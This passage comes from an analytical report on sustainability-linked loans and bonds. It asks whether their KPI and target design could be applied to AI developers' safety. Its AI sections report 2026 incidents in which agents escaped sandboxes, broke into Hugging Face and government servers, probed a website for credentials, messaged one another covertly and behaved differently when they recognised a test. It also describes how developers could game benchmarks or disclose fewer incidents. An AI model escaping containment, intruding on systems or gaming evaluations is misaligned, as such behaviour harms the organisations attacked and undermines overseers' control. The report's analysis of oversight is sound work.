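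Investors have become more comfortable with risks they once thought too hard to model. In 2025 insurers sold more than $5 billion of catastrophe bonds with some exposure to wildfires, over twice the 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025). But insurers have long records of wildfire claims, and there is no comparable record for AI disasters.

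An unclear definition would also cause trouble in a performance-linked bond, but less money would be at stake. On $500 million of debt, a dispute over a 25 bp step-up involves $1.25 million a year, while one over a catastrophe trigger could involve the full $500 million. Developers and investors may therefore accept an imperfect safety target in a performance-linked bond that they would reject as the trigger for an event-linked one.

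## Choosing indicators and setting targets that are not already met

A borrower and its lenders may agree easily on a target because the borrower can meet it without changing what it does. Whether a target is that easy depends largely on which KPI the contract measures and how far the target is from where that KPI was already heading.

### What issuers chose to measure

Feldhütter and colleagues sorted the KPIs in 722 sustainability-linked bonds by type. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, did the same for loans that listed EU and US companies took out between 2017 and 2022. They could find the KPIs for only 364 of the 595 loans they began with.

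| KPI | Share of 722 bonds | Share of the 741 KPIs in 364 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 57% | 33% |
| Renewable energy | 17% | 7% |
| ESG rating | 9% | 9% |
| Workforce diversity | 5% | 9% |
| Other | 32% | 41% |

The bond column adds up to more than 100% because a bond with several KPIs counts in several rows. In the loan column, "other" includes energy efficiency, waste and accidents at work.

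Emissions KPIs are even more common when measured by money raised. Bonds with an emissions KPI make up about 72% of the value in Feldhütter and colleagues' data. Godemer's article for the research firm BloombergNEF, *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact*, puts the share at 69%. *Reforming Sustainability-Linked Bonds by Strengthening Investor Trust* (2024) gives 54%, probably because it counts bonds with several KPIs differently.

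Emissions suit this kind of contract because many companies have published them for years under common accounting rules. But emissions KPIs can differ widely in which emissions they cover. Of those in use in 2022, 33% covered only scope 1 (the issuer's own emissions), 44% covered two scopes and 22% covered all three, according to figures in *Reforming Sustainability-Linked Bonds by Strengthening Investor Trust*.

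### Why ESG ratings fell out of favour

Early issuers often used an ESG rating as the KPI. It condenses many issues into one grade, and an outside agency reviews it at least once a year, so the borrower need not hire a separate verifier. But in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a study of 208 bonds sold up to the end of 2021, Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022) report that ratings became less common because of doubts about their transparency and accuracy. Auzepy and colleagues found that the use of ratings in loans also declined steadily.

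Rating agencies do not fully disclose their methods, and they often disagree about the same company. A borrower can therefore choose the agency whose method suits it best. A rating can also change because the agency revises its method, and the borrower then pays a higher or lower interest rate without having done anything. Because a rating covers many issues, a company can raise it by improving its disclosure while its main environmental problem gets worse.

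Large buyers and trade bodies have discouraged the use of ESG ratings as targets. The European Central Bank's asset purchase programme accepts sustainability-linked bonds with environmental targets but does not accept a better ESG rating as a target. The Loan Market Association, a trade body, recommends that a borrower using a rating explain why it best reflects the main ESG challenges of its business. Tying an AI developer's loan margin to its grade on a published safety scorecard would raise similar problems.

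### What "ambitious" means in the voluntary principles

Under ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), the guidelines of the International Capital Market Association, a KPI should be material to the issuer's core business and under its management's control. Outsiders should be able to verify it and compare it with a benchmark. The target should be a material improvement that goes beyond "business as usual". To show this, the issuer should combine several comparisons:

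- its own record, with at least three years of figures where feasible
- its peers, either their average or the best of them
- the science, such as an emissions path consistent with the Paris Agreement

The Loan Market Association's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), the equivalent for loans, also require targets to exceed what regulation already demands and to stay ambitious throughout the life of the loan, which normally means a new target for each year. But the principles join the three comparisons with "and/or", so a borrower can rely on whichever one makes its target look most ambitious.

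Neither body defines business as usual or states how far beyond it a target must go. In a clear case given by the law firm CMS, a company whose workforce is 51% male and 49% female could not credibly adopt a 50% parity target. Most cases are harder, and the three comparisons can give conflicting results, as they did in General Mills' second-party opinion.

Of the three comparisons, the company's own record is the most useful to a lender asking whether the term will change anything. A company that has long lagged its industry can set a target that looks weak beside its peers but would require it to change substantially. A company that is already ahead can set a target that looks strong beside its peers but would require little change. Comparisons with peers and science instead help show whether a company is doing its share.

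### Estimating the chance of a miss

Feldhütter and colleagues turn the comparison with a company's own record into a probability. They model the KPI as a random process with drift, in which each year's change is a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random amount. They require at least three yearly figures from the issuer, and estimate the drift, μ, as the average yearly change and the volatility, σ, as the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

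If the latest value is G and the target is K, with T years to go, the expected value on the observation date is G + μT. The uncertainty around it is σ√T. For a KPI that is supposed to fall, such as emissions, the chance of a miss is

P(miss) = Φ((G + μT − K) / (σ√T))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the expected value is exactly on target, the chance of a miss is 50%. For a KPI that is supposed to rise, the signs are reversed.

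General Mills emitted 0.88 million tonnes under scopes 1 and 2 in 2018, 0.71 million in 2019 and 0.75 million in 2020. Its target for 2025 was 0.59 million. Emissions fell by 0.17 million tonnes in the first year and rose by 0.04 million in the second, an average fall of 0.065 million a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 million. Five more years at that average rate would bring emissions down to 0.425 million tonnes. The standard deviation over five years is about 0.33 million, so the target is half a standard deviation above the expected result, and the chance of missing it is about 31%.

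That calculation assumes the company carries on as before. Feldhütter and colleagues also tried two more optimistic assumptions. In the first, the company's KPI improves twice as fast as it used to, or stays flat if it had been getting worse. In the second, the company also halves the KPI's volatility, for instance by monitoring its progress more closely.

Three or four yearly figures are too few for a reliable estimate, so the method then takes a weighted average, with 25% weight on the estimate from the company's own figures and 75% on the average for all targets. The table applies this method to General Mills, using the published averages for the whole period as the average for all targets.

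| Assumption | General Mills, own record only | General Mills, after the adjustment | Average across the bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace as before | 31% | 37% | 39% |
| Twice the pace | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| Twice the pace, half the volatility | Under 1% | 11% | 14% |

Feldhütter and colleagues conclude that targets are too soft and amount to business as usual. Their headline estimates of the average probability of missing a target range from 14% to 39%, based on 51 bonds whose investors stood to receive the penalty. Only the 39% bears directly on their conclusion, because the 14% figures are based on the assumption that companies have doubled their pace. A target that is easy for a company working twice as hard may still have been a good one.

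The 39% is modest evidence that the average target was soft, because a target set exactly on a company's past trend would give 50%. But the figure is an average over the trading days after each bond was sold, and the estimates were updated whenever a company published new KPI data. Some of the low risk may therefore reflect progress that companies made after issuing the bonds.

The estimate for any single company is also fragile. General Mills' whole downward trend comes from one good year, 2019. If that drop was a one-off and the underlying trend was flat, the same formula gives a 69% chance of missing the target, which makes the target look demanding. A drafter should run the calculation with and without the trend before quoting either number.

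### Scoring the KPIs in loans

Outsiders can rarely run this calculation on a loan because they cannot see the target values. Auzepy and colleagues instead scored each of the 364 loans in their sample on six features drawn from the LMA's principles, giving each feature 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score was 3.47 out of 6, and only 11 loans scored 6.

| Feature | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|
| KPIs match the borrower's published strategy | 60% | 22% |
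| KPIs are financially material to the industry | 30% | 42% |
| KPIs are measurable | 95% | 5% |
| KPIs have an outside benchmark | 15% | 45% |
| Pricing includes a penalty as well as a discount | 40% | 43% |
| An outsider checks the results every year | 48% | 41% |

Borrowers almost always chose quantifiable indicators but seldom gave lenders a way to judge whether the target was demanding. The average score rose from 2.88 in 2017 to 3.71 in 2022, though the 2017 average covers only four loans. Loans with more KPIs tended to score lower, so adding indicators does not make up for weak ones.

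The score partly measures disclosure, since a loan receives no marks for a feature that its borrower kept private. Two of the features also need care in a safety-linked contract. A KPI earns full marks for matching the company's published strategy, but a target the company was already pursuing is the most likely to be business as usual. A KPI also counts as material only if it is likely to affect the company's own finances, so one that tracked harm to the public from an AI system could score nothing for materiality, even though that harm may be the reason for having the term.

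In an earlier draft covering 291 loans to EU companies, Auzepy and colleagues found that borrowers with weaker ESG performance also set weaker KPIs. If AI developers behave the same way, those that most need to change their conduct will propose the easiest targets, and lenders that accept borrowers' own proposals will have the least effect on these developers.

### Targets that asked little

Ul Haq and Doumbia cite press criticism of Teva, a pharmaceutical company, for attaching unambitious KPIs to $5 billion of bonds. They also describe Amedes, a German medical diagnostics company, which tried to arrange a loan whose KPIs were its employees' accident rate and the share of electric vehicles in its fleet. Both can be measured and improved, but vehicles are a minor part of a diagnostics company's business.

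Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, signed a sustainability-linked loan in 2021 before it had adopted any official sustainability KPIs, according to Auzepy and colleagues. They also found a KPI defined as the number of people the company had positively affected, which the borrower was to measure "in good faith". A lender could rarely prove that a borrower had missed such a target.

None of these criticisms from the press and research shows that a company had already met its target on the day it signed. More broadly, the Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, found that fewer than a fifth of sustainability-linked bonds followed market best practice, according to Eco-Business' *ICMA unveils new guidance for nature-themed bonds*. But a bond can fall short of best practice for reasons other than an easy target, such as poor reporting.

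### Whether a high success rate shows easy targets

Companies that consistently meet their targets may be working hard to do so. Feldhütter and colleagues cite a NatWest count in which 86% of selected European and US bonds were on track at the end of 2022, and they attribute the low rate of misses to easy targets. But in their own model, companies that continue at their previous pace succeed only 61% of the time, while companies that double their pace succeed 86% of the time. NatWest's figure is therefore at least as consistent with companies doubling their pace as with companies carrying on as before.

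The match may be a coincidence, since the two samples differ and being on track is not the same as meeting a target. Another possible explanation is that a company knows which projects it has already approved, while the model uses only past figures. A utility that has decided to close a coal plant in three years can offer a target that looks far beyond its trend, meet it easily, and appear to have doubled its efforts.

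Suppose two manufacturers each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and each promises its lender to reach 85,000 in five years. The first has been cutting 4,000 tonnes a year and expects to reach 80,000 without doing anything new. The second has never cut its emissions and must replace its furnaces. If both meet the target, both count as successes, but only the second had to change how it operated. The loan caused that change only if the company would not have replaced the furnaces without it.

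Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- **Plans at signing.** Budgets and board approvals from before the loan show which improvements the company had already decided to make.
- **A change in trend compared with similar companies.** If emissions fall faster after signing, and faster than at comparable companies with ordinary debt, the target is more likely to have mattered. Auzepy and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found no significant change in borrowers' ESG ratings, though a broad rating could miss an improvement in one KPI.
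- **The source of the improvement.** New equipment is different from a fall in production or the purchase of certificates.
- **The margin of success.** A company that beats its target by a long way was probably not acting to avoid the penalty. Results just inside the target suggest that the penalty mattered, but they can also be a sign of manipulated figures.

An easy target may still have some value if the company might otherwise abandon its plans. A utility that has announced a plant closure could reverse the decision when power prices rise, and a step-up would make the reversal a little more expensive. Likewise, a term that only required an AI developer to follow its current safety framework would have some value if competition were pushing the developer to weaken it.

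### A test for a proposed target

A drafter can run five checks on a proposed target before signing. General Mills' bond shows what each check would have revealed in October 2021.

1. **Work out how much of the problem the KPI covers.** The cut that General Mills promised came to less than 1% of its total emissions.
2. **Compare the target with the latest figure, the law and the borrower's other contracts.** The company had not yet met the target. But its revolving credit facility, renewed six months earlier, already rewarded it for using renewable electricity.
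3. **Compare the required pace with the past pace.** The target required a cut of about 0.032 million tonnes a year. The company had averaged 0.065 million over the previous two years, about twice as much.
4. **Calculate the chance of a miss if nothing changes.** A result below 50% means the target is easier than the trend. For General Mills it was 31%, or 69% if the trend was really flat, so this check was inconclusive.
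5. **Ask for the borrower's own forecast.** The forecast should list the projects it has already approved and what each will contribute. If they add up to the target, the target is business as usual.

The fifth check matters most. On its restated baseline, General Mills could have met the target just by buying enough renewable power to cut its scope 2 emissions by a little over a third. If the drafter had relied on the fourth check alone, the target would have moved to the trend, at 0.425 million tonnes, a cut of about 43%. General Mills would have met that too, since its fiscal 2025 emissions were about 0.355 million tonnes. Only a question about its plans for buying electricity could have shown how little a 21% cut would require. ICMA and the LMA already recommend that issuers explain how they intend to reach their targets, in numbers where possible, so this is a normal request.

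If the borrower refuses to share a forecast, the drafter can assume the past trend will continue and set the target well beyond it. This is harder with an AI developer, which may have only one or two comparable readings of a safety measure, too few to estimate a trend. The developer's own forecast is then the main evidence, and the lender should ask the developer to certify it.

Business as usual can also mean getting worse. Suppose a developer tested its main models for ten weeks before release in one year, nine in the next and seven in the third. On that trend it would test for about five and a half weeks next year, and the formula gives a 98% chance that it would miss a target of seven. Staying at seven weeks would therefore require a real change. But the voluntary principles call for a material improvement in the KPI, so on a literal reading a target that only stopped the decline would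 not qualify. A safety-linked contract should instead measure ambition against what the developer would do without the target.

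## Choosing indicators of AI safety

A lender needs a figure that tracks an AI developer's safety before it can ask what the developer would have done without a target. A power company can report tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas an AI developer has test results, incident logs, grades from outside reviewers and records of its own procedures.

A drafter can ask whether each of these indicators tracks a harm that matters, whether someone outside the company can measure it, whether it has a reliable baseline, and whether the developer can improve it without becoming safer. Even an emissions KPI can do badly on some of these criteria. General Mills' figures were easy to check but left out most of its emissions.

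### Why AI risk has no equivalent of the tonne

Companies convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on how much it warms the planet, usually over a century. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that defines scopes 1, 2 and 3, a company multiplies the fuel it burned by a published emission factor. A factory that burns 10,000 megawatt-hours of natural gas emits about 1,800 tonnes, and two accountants with the same gas bills will get nearly the same answer. A tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a company can add up the emissions from its factories and compare the total with last year's.

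Catastrophic AI risk combines the probability of an event that has not happened with the damage it would do. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a safer developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The riskier developer has a 99.0% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and the safer developer has a 99.9% chance. A lender watching both for that decade would almost certainly see two clean records, although one developer was ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe each year. The risk also depends on things no developer controls, such as the defenses of hospitals and power grids.

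Developers' own safety frameworks do not provide a unit for measuring risk either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit has outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that the thresholds in these frameworks are rarely quantitative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards. A lender has to choose a measurable indicator that it believes is associated with lower risk.

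### Evaluation results

Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. The best-known capability measure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR gives software tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own, and times human experts on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time a human needs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

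A longer horizon makes a model more useful as well as more dangerous, so a lender that charged more for longer horizons would penalize the developer for improving its product. A contract could instead use the horizon as a threshold, requiring extra safeguards once a model passed, say, eight hours. But the measure did not keep up with the models. On January 29, 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On May 8, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 20-hour threshold written into a five-year loan in January would therefore have become unusable before the first annual test.

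Measured time horizons are uncertain even below 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times might lower recent models' horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A measured horizon of ten hours might therefore really be seven, or four. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, so a model with a ten-hour horizon on software could have one of six to fifteen minutes on those tasks. A lender also cannot count on having a figure, because METR chooses which models to measure. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without one.

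Developers could also influence the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models in 2025 scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to game the measure.

Tests of behaviour are closer to what a lender cares about. A safety-linked contract might define one like this:

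One possible indicator is the percentage of runs in which the developer's most capable model takes an action its instructions forbid, measured over at least 500 runs of a test that an outside evaluator writes and keeps secret.

At least one figure of this type has been published. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). A contract would need more than 122 runs. A developer with a true rate of 8.2% and a target of 5% would have about a 12% chance of passing a 122-run test by luck, but less than a 1% chance of passing a 500-run test.

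Like energy efficiency, the KPI is measured under standard conditions, and the product may behave differently outside the laboratory. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. AI models can do something similar without their developers intending it. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described agents that had reasoned at length about how a test's grader would score them. A model that recognizes a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would in actual use.

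The baseline is also hard to preserve. If the evaluator reuses the same test every year, the questions may leak or become too easy for newer models. If it writes a new test, a better score may only mean that the new test is easier. It can run both tests on the same model to link the two scales, but this doubles the work. The old test also still has to be hard enough to give a meaningful result. Most current safety benchmarks are easy to pass. In the Future of Life Institute's index, one reviewer described passing them as "basic functionality", and several pointed out that companies with strong scores had also caused serious harm.

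### Incident counts

A count of real incidents avoids the problem of artificial tests. Its counterpart in sustainability-linked loans is the workplace accident rate, which companies usually state per million hours worked because a larger workforce has more accidents. An AI version would also need a denominator:

> The indicator is the number of outside organisations whose systems the developer's agents entered without permission during the year, per million agent runs, regardless of who discovered the entry.

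Lenders would have had plenty of incidents to count in 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the number of agents involved in the hundreds. Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. Cross counts a total of five cases in July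 and August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

The Google case shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible for an incident. On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and confidential test records. Trajectory Labs, the research company running the agents, identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI could not confirm this independently, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a retelling of a BleepingComputer report on the Russian technology site AndreyEx. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The specimen definition refers to "the developer's agents", which leaves it unclear whether Google would have to count this incident. A contract that covers only agents the developer runs itself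 would leave out most of the world's use of the model, while one that also covers customers' agents would make the developer pay for incidents caused by instructions it did not write.

Counts also vary with how an incident is defined. California sued OpenAI on November 16, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic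 and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A borrower and its lenders could therefore reach counts that differ by a factor of a thousand, even if they were acting in good faith.

A penalty on reported incidents would reward developers for reporting fewer of them. Suppose the interest rate on a $1 billion loan rose by 25 bp if the developer reported more than 50 incidents in a year. If California's figures are right and all the incidents fell in one year, OpenAI would have met the target with the 27 it had made public. If it had published all 80, it would have owed an extra $2.5 million in interest.

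Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because the reported number is the product of three others:

reported incidents = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents, detects 30% of them and discloses 90% of those, so it reports 27. The next year it improves its safeguards and its monitoring. It has 60 incidents, detects 80% of them and still discloses 90% of those, so it reports 43. The KPI has risen by 60% even though incidents have fallen by 40%. If the developer had cut its monitoring budget instead, its KPI would have improved. Poor detection is a real possibility, since OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

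OpenAI has complained about a similar effect in the lawsuit. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, after OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. California, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries and answering subpoenas with little beyond public material. On either account, a lender should not rely on a number that the borrower can lower by disclosing less.

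An outside list of incidents would help a little. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it hid. But METR can list only documented cases, so a secretive developer would still look better than an open one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

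A lender could instead count only the incidents that someone else discovers or discloses first. The July intrusion would count because Hugging Face announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. This rule would give developers a reason to search harder for incidents and disclose them sooner, though a developer could still escape the penalty if its victims never noticed.

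### Third-party grades

Lenders could let a third party weigh all this evidence, as early sustainability-linked issuers did when they chose ESG ratings as their indicators. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven academics and policy experts read evidence on 37 indicators and grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages the six area grades into an overall score on the American scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0.

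| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

A contract could require "an overall grade of at least C+ in every edition published during the life of the loan", but whether a developer met that requirement could depend heavily on chance. OpenAI, for example, scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the same publication gives its grade as C+ instead of C. If five reviewers graded each area, two of them could raise OpenAI's overall score by 0.02 by grading it one step higher in a single area. On a $1 billion loan with a 25 bp penalty, those two reviewers would decide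 whether OpenAI paid an extra $2.5 million a year. A contract would reduce this problem if it used the score instead of the letter and moved the margin gradually as the score changed.

Like an ESG rating, the grade can change when the method changes. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Five of the eight companies in both editions changed grade, and a lender could not tell how much of each change was due to the company's conduct. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, considers the index unsuited to its approach.

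A developer could raise its grade through disclosure alone. The indicators include answering the institute's survey and signing several voluntary commitments. If Mistral matched Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and changed nothing else, its overall grade would rise from F to D-. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Lenders may not want a loan's interest rate to depend on the borrower's position on legislation, whether or not they support this prohibition.

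The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026, compared with five of eight for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025). The reviewers judged evidence collected up to June 3 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a grade of only C+. They had no way of knowing that on May 26 OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block it.

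The borrower neither writes the index nor chooses its reviewers, which is one advantage it has over the other candidates. The index helps a lender decide what to ask before signing, but it would make a poor KPI.

### Conduct

A lender can also measure whether a developer carries out specific safety procedures. This is closer to a renewable energy KPI, which counts something a company does because people expect it to reduce emissions. Four candidates are specific enough to write down:

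| KPI | Specimen definition | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Share of major models that an evaluator acceptable to the lenders tested for at least four weeks before staff used them widely | Restrict what the evaluator may see |
| Notification | Days from the first internal alert or outside report, whichever came earlier, to telling the affected organisation | Decide late that an alert was an incident |
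| Audit findings | Share of serious findings that the developer fixed by the agreed deadline, as confirmed by the auditor | Argue findings down from serious to minor |
| Risk reports | Share of the reports promised in the safety framework at signing that the developer published on time | Publish a thin or heavily redacted report |

Outside testing is currently weak enough to leave room for improvement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers pay their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing fitted with internal use, and it said that testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. The specimen definition therefore counts from internal use. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, and the main one was never meant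 for release.

The length of access matters because METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement alone. Scope matters too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to analyse only July 7 to 13 of the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages, but the period OpenAI chose left out the warning signs in May and June, as well as July 19, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

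More recent arrangements give evaluators wider access. OpenAI has begun a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce can examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A lender could require the same statement from any evaluator whose work counts towards a KPI.

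Notification time seems the easiest of the four to measure, since it is a number of days. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident on July 21, but the length of the delay depends on which event it is counted from.

| Possible start of the clock | Date | Days to July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reached the internet without permission | May 26 | 56 |
| OpenAI opened a security incident | July 5 | 16 |
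| Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 10 |
| Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | July 16 | 5 |
| OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity | July 19 | 2 |
| OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face | July 20 | 1 |

With a three-day target, OpenAI would have passed on the last two definitions and failed on the other four. The clock cannot fairly start with an intrusion that nobody has noticed, but starting it when the developer understands what happened rewards a slow investigation. The specimen definition starts it at the first internal alert or the first outside report, whichever is earlier, which would usually be hard to postpone. That starting point could still be disputed. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, though the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the significance.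 According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, but in its August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alert and that it then notified Hugging Face.

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. A notification KPI could make OpenAI's borrowing costs depend on whether it keeps that promise.

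Audit findings have no usable baseline yet, so a first audit would have to set one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no independent audit at Anthropic, though Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. The percentage of findings fixed could also mislead, since a developer that fixed 19 minor problems and ignored one that let agents reach the internet would score 95%. Limiting the KPI to serious findings solves this only if the auditor decides which findings are serious.

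Promised risk reports have a different weakness, because the developer makes the promise and can change it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. If a KPI refers to "the developer's safety framework, as amended", the developer could weaken the KPI by amending the framework. The contract should attach the version in force at signing and list the reports by name and date.

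### Whether conduct KPIs measure safety or paperwork

Conduct KPIs do better than the alternatives on three of the four questions. An outsider can check whether an evaluator had four weeks of access. The baseline is often simply whether the developer did the same thing last year. More capable models do not make these KPIs obsolete, whereas they did make METR's time horizon obsolete. Management also controls whether the KPI is met, as ICMA's principles recommend, so a miss reflects a decision and not bad luck. The failures of 2026 involved this kind of conduct, such as warnings not reaching the right people and staff using models before outsiders had finished testing them.

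The case against procedural indicators is that a developer can follow every procedure and remain dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's work on whistleblowing, Meta's policy scored reasonably well on paper while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers found similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. A KPI based on the quality of the written policy would have rewarded all four for documents that did not describe how they behaved. There is also no long record showing how much a given amount of outside testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe, as there is for fuel and emissions. Tying money to a procedure also gives managers a reason to spend as little on it as the definition allows.

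The objection is strongest for KPIs that a developer can satisfy by producing a document, such as a risk report. It is weaker where the procedure itself limits the damage, and an episode on September 20 shows the difference. According to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI would still have done well on a KPI for having a monitoring system or for time to detection.

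The time from alert to shutdown would have recorded a failure, and it is probably the better KPI. It is material because an escaped agent can do harm for as long as it keeps running. If the allegation is accurate, the September episode gives a rough baseline of two hours. As with incident counts, developers could game this KPI by raising fewer alerts. Lenders could reduce that risk with unannounced drills, in which an outside team stages a harmless escape and times the response. To pass, the developer would have to detect the escape as well as stop it.

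## Recalculating baselines and resetting targets

Suppose a loan to an AI developer uses the time from an alert to the agent's shutdown as its KPI, with a target of one hour. Three years later, the developer's agents may run mostly on customers' computers, where the developer cannot stop them, or a new monitoring system may stop every agent within seconds. The target would then be impossible or trivial to meet. Emissions targets go out of date too, so many sustainability-linked contracts allow the baseline, KPI or target to change before the debt matures. But a borrower that can update an outdated target may also be able to loosen one it is about to miss.

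### Why contracts allow changes

A company that buys a factory takes on its emissions, and a company that sells one sheds them, even if the factory runs as before. According to Mayer Brown's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2023), a law firm's guide to drafting these bonds, new science can also require an issuer to calculate a KPI differently. Restating past figures can change a target. If General Mills' bond target had been adjusted for the company's later restatement of its 2020 emissions to about 793,000 tons, the target would have risen from 590,000 tons to 626,000.

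Governments can also make a target harder or easier to meet. Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023) describes how some issuers were affected when governments temporarily replaced Russian gas with domestic coal after the invasion of Ukraine. A new law can make a target too easy. California, New York and the EU now require leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks (Anthropic, 2026), so a KPI for publishing one would reward a developer for complying with the law.

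A KPI can also disappear if its publisher stops producing it. Lenders faced this problem when LIBOR, the reference rate in many older loans, ended. Loan agreements now often set out how to replace a reference rate. Typically the borrower and the agent (the bank that administers the loan) propose a substitute, which takes effect after five business days unless lenders holding a majority of the loan object. A loan tied to METR's time horizon would need a similar clause.

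### Who decides

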